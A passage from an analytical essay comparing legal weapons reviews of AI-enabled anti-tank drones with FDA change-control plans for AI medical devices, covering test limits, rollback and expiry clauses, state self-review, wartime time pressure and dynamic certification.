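| Legal sign-off | Two lawyers, one of whom worked on the original review, have five working days to confirm that the manufacturer followed the plan, that the tests support release and that nothing else has undermined the original finding. If they cannot, the new version needs a full review. |
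| Rollback | Every unit keeps version 1. It returns to that version if operators reject 12 or more civilian vehicles in five patrols, or if anyone reports an attack on a protected vehicle. |
| Expiry | The plan ends after one release or 12 months, whichever comes first. It ends at once if the state's legal obligations change or the opponent starts to disguise carriers as civilian vehicles. |

A version that still misidentified 0.5% of civilian vehicles would stay within the limit of 12 errors about four times in five, while one at the state's 1% maximum would do so about one time in 25. On patrols with 200 civilian vehicles, a version with a 0.5% error rate would trigger the rollback by chance in less than 1% of five-patrol checks, and one with a 2% rate would trigger it in nearly all of them.

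The plan works only if the manufacturer supplies the evidence. *The Weapon That Changes After You Field It*, an undated post from Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, advises manufacturers to keep change logs that show a state exactly what changed between releases, and to design tests so that each update comes with proof of compliance. The advice is sound, though the post advertises legal services to those manufacturers.

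### What the plan copies and what lawyers must decide

| Clause | Counterpart in a PCCP | Existing practice for weapons | Question that no test score settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Description of modifications | No known advance approval | Who else drives this type of vehicle? |
| Forbidden changes | Limits on intended use and on the listed changes | Reviewers attach conditions to approvals | Which features did the original finding depend on? |
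| Tests | Modification protocol | Trials inform reviews, but each state sets its own standard | Is a 1% error rate acceptable for this target? |
| Legal sign-off | None: the maker releases the update | Two British lawyers sign a full review | Has anything outside the software undermined the finding? |
| Rollback | Update procedures | Commanders can ground a weapon | When does continued use become unreasonable? |
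| Expiry | None in FDA's three-part format | None known | How long will assumptions about the opponent hold? |

The legal questions are harder for the wheeled carrier than for a tank. Police officers and peacekeepers may drive the same model, so software could recognize every carrier correctly and still not determine whose it was. A carrier may also be transporting wounded soldiers, prisoners or villagers who have fled the fighting, and an operator could not see them on the live image. The lawyers might therefore permit attacks only on carriers that are firing or that intelligence has linked to an enemy unit. They should decide this before approving the plan, since better recognition software would not solve the problem.

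The sign-off makes the plan slower than a PCCP, which lets a maker release an update as soon as it passes its tests. It is still worth keeping because a state cannot assume that its opponent will use the carriers in the same way in a year, whereas FDA can reasonably assume that a brain bleed will be the same disease. Signing off is also much less work for the lawyers than a new review, because they have already chosen the tests and settled which vehicles are lawful targets.

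McKee and Colclough's proposal, published by the Lieber Institute, is to leave reviewing modifications to regional lawyers. A plan like this one would also suit that proposal, because those lawyers could see exactly which retraining headquarters had allowed.

### How the two kinds of review differ

| | Weapons review under Article 36 | FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Would international law prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances? | Is the device safe and effective for its stated use, or as safe and effective as a similar device? |
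| Who decides | The state that wants the weapon | FDA decides on the device and any change plan. The maker first judges whether other changes need a submission. |
| Independence | Varies by state; some reviewers work outside the services' chains of command | A regulator separate from the maker |
| Publicity | No duty to publish; states often classify their findings | Public summaries without trade secrets |
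| Access to developers' data | Depends largely on the purchase contract | The maker must submit enough to obtain authorization |
| Ground truth | Clear for a type of vehicle, disputed for proportionality, often hard to obtain after an attack | Usually available from specialists or later tests, with some errors |
| Adversaries | Try to cause mistakes | Seldom a cause of errors; most drift is accidental |
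| Sanctions | No international enforcement of the duty to review; possible liability for unlawful attacks | Warning letters, recalls, seizures, court orders |

A weapon plan cannot fully copy a PCCP's impact assessment, which can weigh benefits to some patients against risks to others. Proportionality also involves weighing, but it applies to each attack. Suppose an update halved the number of civilians killed over a year but made the drone unable to tell ambulances from carriers. The lower total would not make it lawful to attack an ambulance. The tests therefore need separate limits for protected vehicles, however good the overall result.

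A state also has less power than FDA to obtain a developer's data. FDA can refuse to authorize a device if the maker withholds the necessary data. A state that has already bought 300 drones can refuse an update, but may then have to fight without the update.

### Can a state be trusted with its own plan?

Under the drone's plan, the state that wants the weapon also writes the rules, runs the tests and signs the release. Goussac and Liivoja write for the Lieber Institute that, when states were drafting the Protocol, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support. The advocacy group Article 36, named after the provision, considers national reviews insufficient for autonomous weapons and wants states to agree on common rules.

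A state's finding that a weapon is lawful does not bind other states. A blog post published by the ICRC (2019) attributes this point to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the provision.

An advance plan would make it harder for a state to judge its own weapon leniently, though it would not supply an outside judge. Suppose the retrained software misidentifies 14 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles. Without a plan, officials could call the 0.7% error rate good enough because it is below 1%. If a plan had set a written limit of 12, they would have to override it, and an inspector or a court could later ask why. This helps only if someone outside the project can see the file.

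Secrecy is harder to reduce for a weapon than for medical software. An opponent who learned that the drone could now recognize the carrier might disguise it, so the state has good reason to hide the planned change. It has less reason to hide how many plans it has approved, what kinds of change no plan may include, or how many updates have failed. Goussac and Liivoja think that openness about procedure can build confidence between states even if the results of reviews stay secret. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could review what stays secret by comparing a sample of updates with their plans.

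### Will there be time in a war?

Armed forces may not want to wait even five days. Under the US military AI strategy of January 2026, a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, according to Holland & Knight. The board's targets include "blockers" in test and evaluation. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Holland & Knight's list of targets does not include legal review. But as Buchan notes, the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy, so a broad reading of the board's power could include those reviews.

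A plan can save time because lawyers and testers do most of the slow work before the emergency. In the case of the opponent who puts tires on tanks, a plan could include new coverings on vehicles that the drone already recognizes, and testers could have pictures of loaded civilian trucks ready. The manufacturer would still have to retrain the software, but nobody would first have to argue about which tests to run.

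Writing a plan takes a lot of time, though. Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*, reports that lawyers at a May 2025 conference warned device companies not to underestimate the time needed. A state could not write a plan for every possible trick, and a change made in response to an unforeseen one would still need an ordinary review. In an urgent case, the state's lawyers could do a shorter review and limit the new version to areas where surveillance had found no civilians.

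An emergency clause that let commanders skip the tests would defeat the plan's purpose. The people most eager for the update would decide when to skip testing, and they would do so when the update was least familiar.

### Keeping the plan from becoming a blank check

A plan to "retrain the drone as needed to keep pace with enemy vehicles" would allow almost any change. The lawyers should include a change only if they can name a test result that would make them refuse it. They can name one for the wheeled carrier but not for "enemy vehicles" in general.

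*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the law on negligence and directors' duties. It argues that a responsible official could not authorize an AI agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. In the drone's plan, the list of forbidden changes limits the drone's authority, and the rollback and expiry clauses revoke it.

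A series of narrow plans could still have a broad effect. If five plans each added one type of vehicle, the drone would have five new kinds of target that no lawyer had considered together. The state could require a full review after every second plan and compare each new version with version 1.

### Dynamic certification

A state could also approve very little at first and more as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that regulators certify particular combinations of use and context and keep revising the list. They compare this to how the FDA first allows a drug for limited uses under close supervision, then permits broader uses as studies and monitoring show it is safe and effective.

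Testing has three stages, and a system can move back as well as forward:

1. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or a computer model, where designers can still change the system cheaply.
2. In transitional testing, the system operates in the real world under close control. Testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, people use the system within the certified limits while others monitor it closely. Some failures appear only here, because the system does what its designers wanted but not what its users expected.

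Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection. It has an accident if it lands where a delivery robot is. In their model, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁ and regains it with probability p₂. At first the designers know neither probability and assume they are equal. The model then predicts that the drone, flying the best available route, will deliver its package without an accident at least 93% of the time.

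If trials show that the two probabilities differ, the designers recalculate. They might then certify the drone only where p₁ is at most 15%. A suburb might meet that limit, but a city center might not, because concrete buildings block the signal. The designers could install a better radio or add signal towers. They could also restrict the drone to landing on roofs, away from the robot. In the model, this restriction made deliveries safe whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, although the drone might have to wait a long time on a roof.

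Later work describes the same approach. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) stresses that a system should gain autonomy in small steps and that its developers should record their decisions. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again" when the environment changes.

For the anti-tank drone, the list would begin with one entry, allowing it to propose armored vehicles as targets to an operator in open desert in clear daylight. To add dusk, forces could fly the drone without its warhead and compare its proposals with what ground observers saw. If retraining cut the error rate at dusk from 5% to well below 1%, the lawyers could consider adding dusk to the list. If the retrained version did worse in daylight, they could keep the old version for daytime or remove the daylight entry. This is a good answer to the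 blank-check objection because each new permission needs its own evidence.

Opponents make the method less reliable for weapons. The delivery robot in the model moves at random, but an enemy chooses where to go. An enemy can also raise p₁ from 5% to nearly 100% by switching on a jammer, so a limit based on peacetime measurements would not show where the drone is safe to use. A weapon's designers should instead look for a design that, like the rooftop landings, stays safe even if the connection fails every time. One example is the anti-tank drone's rule of breaking off an attack when it loses contact.

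Dynamic certification is still a research proposal, and the delivery drone exists only in a model. Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that any guarantee may rest on mistaken assumptions and that the law would have to define acceptable stages of deployment. Kwik based his iterative review of weapons on their work. He admits that provisional approval may conflict with a treaty that requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", but he thinks relying on a reviewer's reasonable belief, based on the information available at the time, fits the spirit of the law.

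### What medical regulators could borrow

Weapons reviewers can set specific conditions of use. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer should allow only against unoccupied structures or vehicles. The FDA also authorizes a device for a stated use, but American doctors are generally allowed to use it in other ways, and a hospital may not notice that it is using the device outside the tested conditions.

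FDA could ask for more detailed conditions of use for AI devices. The CT program's conditions might list the tested scanner brands, the range of slice thickness and the ages of patients. They might also cover the people who work with the program, as the drone's conditions do. For example, they might require a radiologist to read every unflagged scan within a set number of hours, so that a scan with a missed bleed would not wait all night.

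Written conditions are easy to forget. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners with the new brand, on which the cleared program finds 80% of bleeds instead of 90%. The program would miss 50 more bleeds per 10,000 scans, even if page 40 of the manual warned against using it with that brand. Buchan quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who writes that a weapons review may call for "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". The CT program's maker could do this by having the program check the scanner's brand in each image file. The drone's reviewers could have required the manufacturer to remove the automatic attack mode instead of telling operators to keep it off.

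Blocking a use is not always the safer choice in medicine. If the program rejected every scan from the new brand, the hospital would lose a tool that still found four in five bleeds. A warning on each of those scans would probably be better for patients, as long as radiologists did not learn to ignore it.
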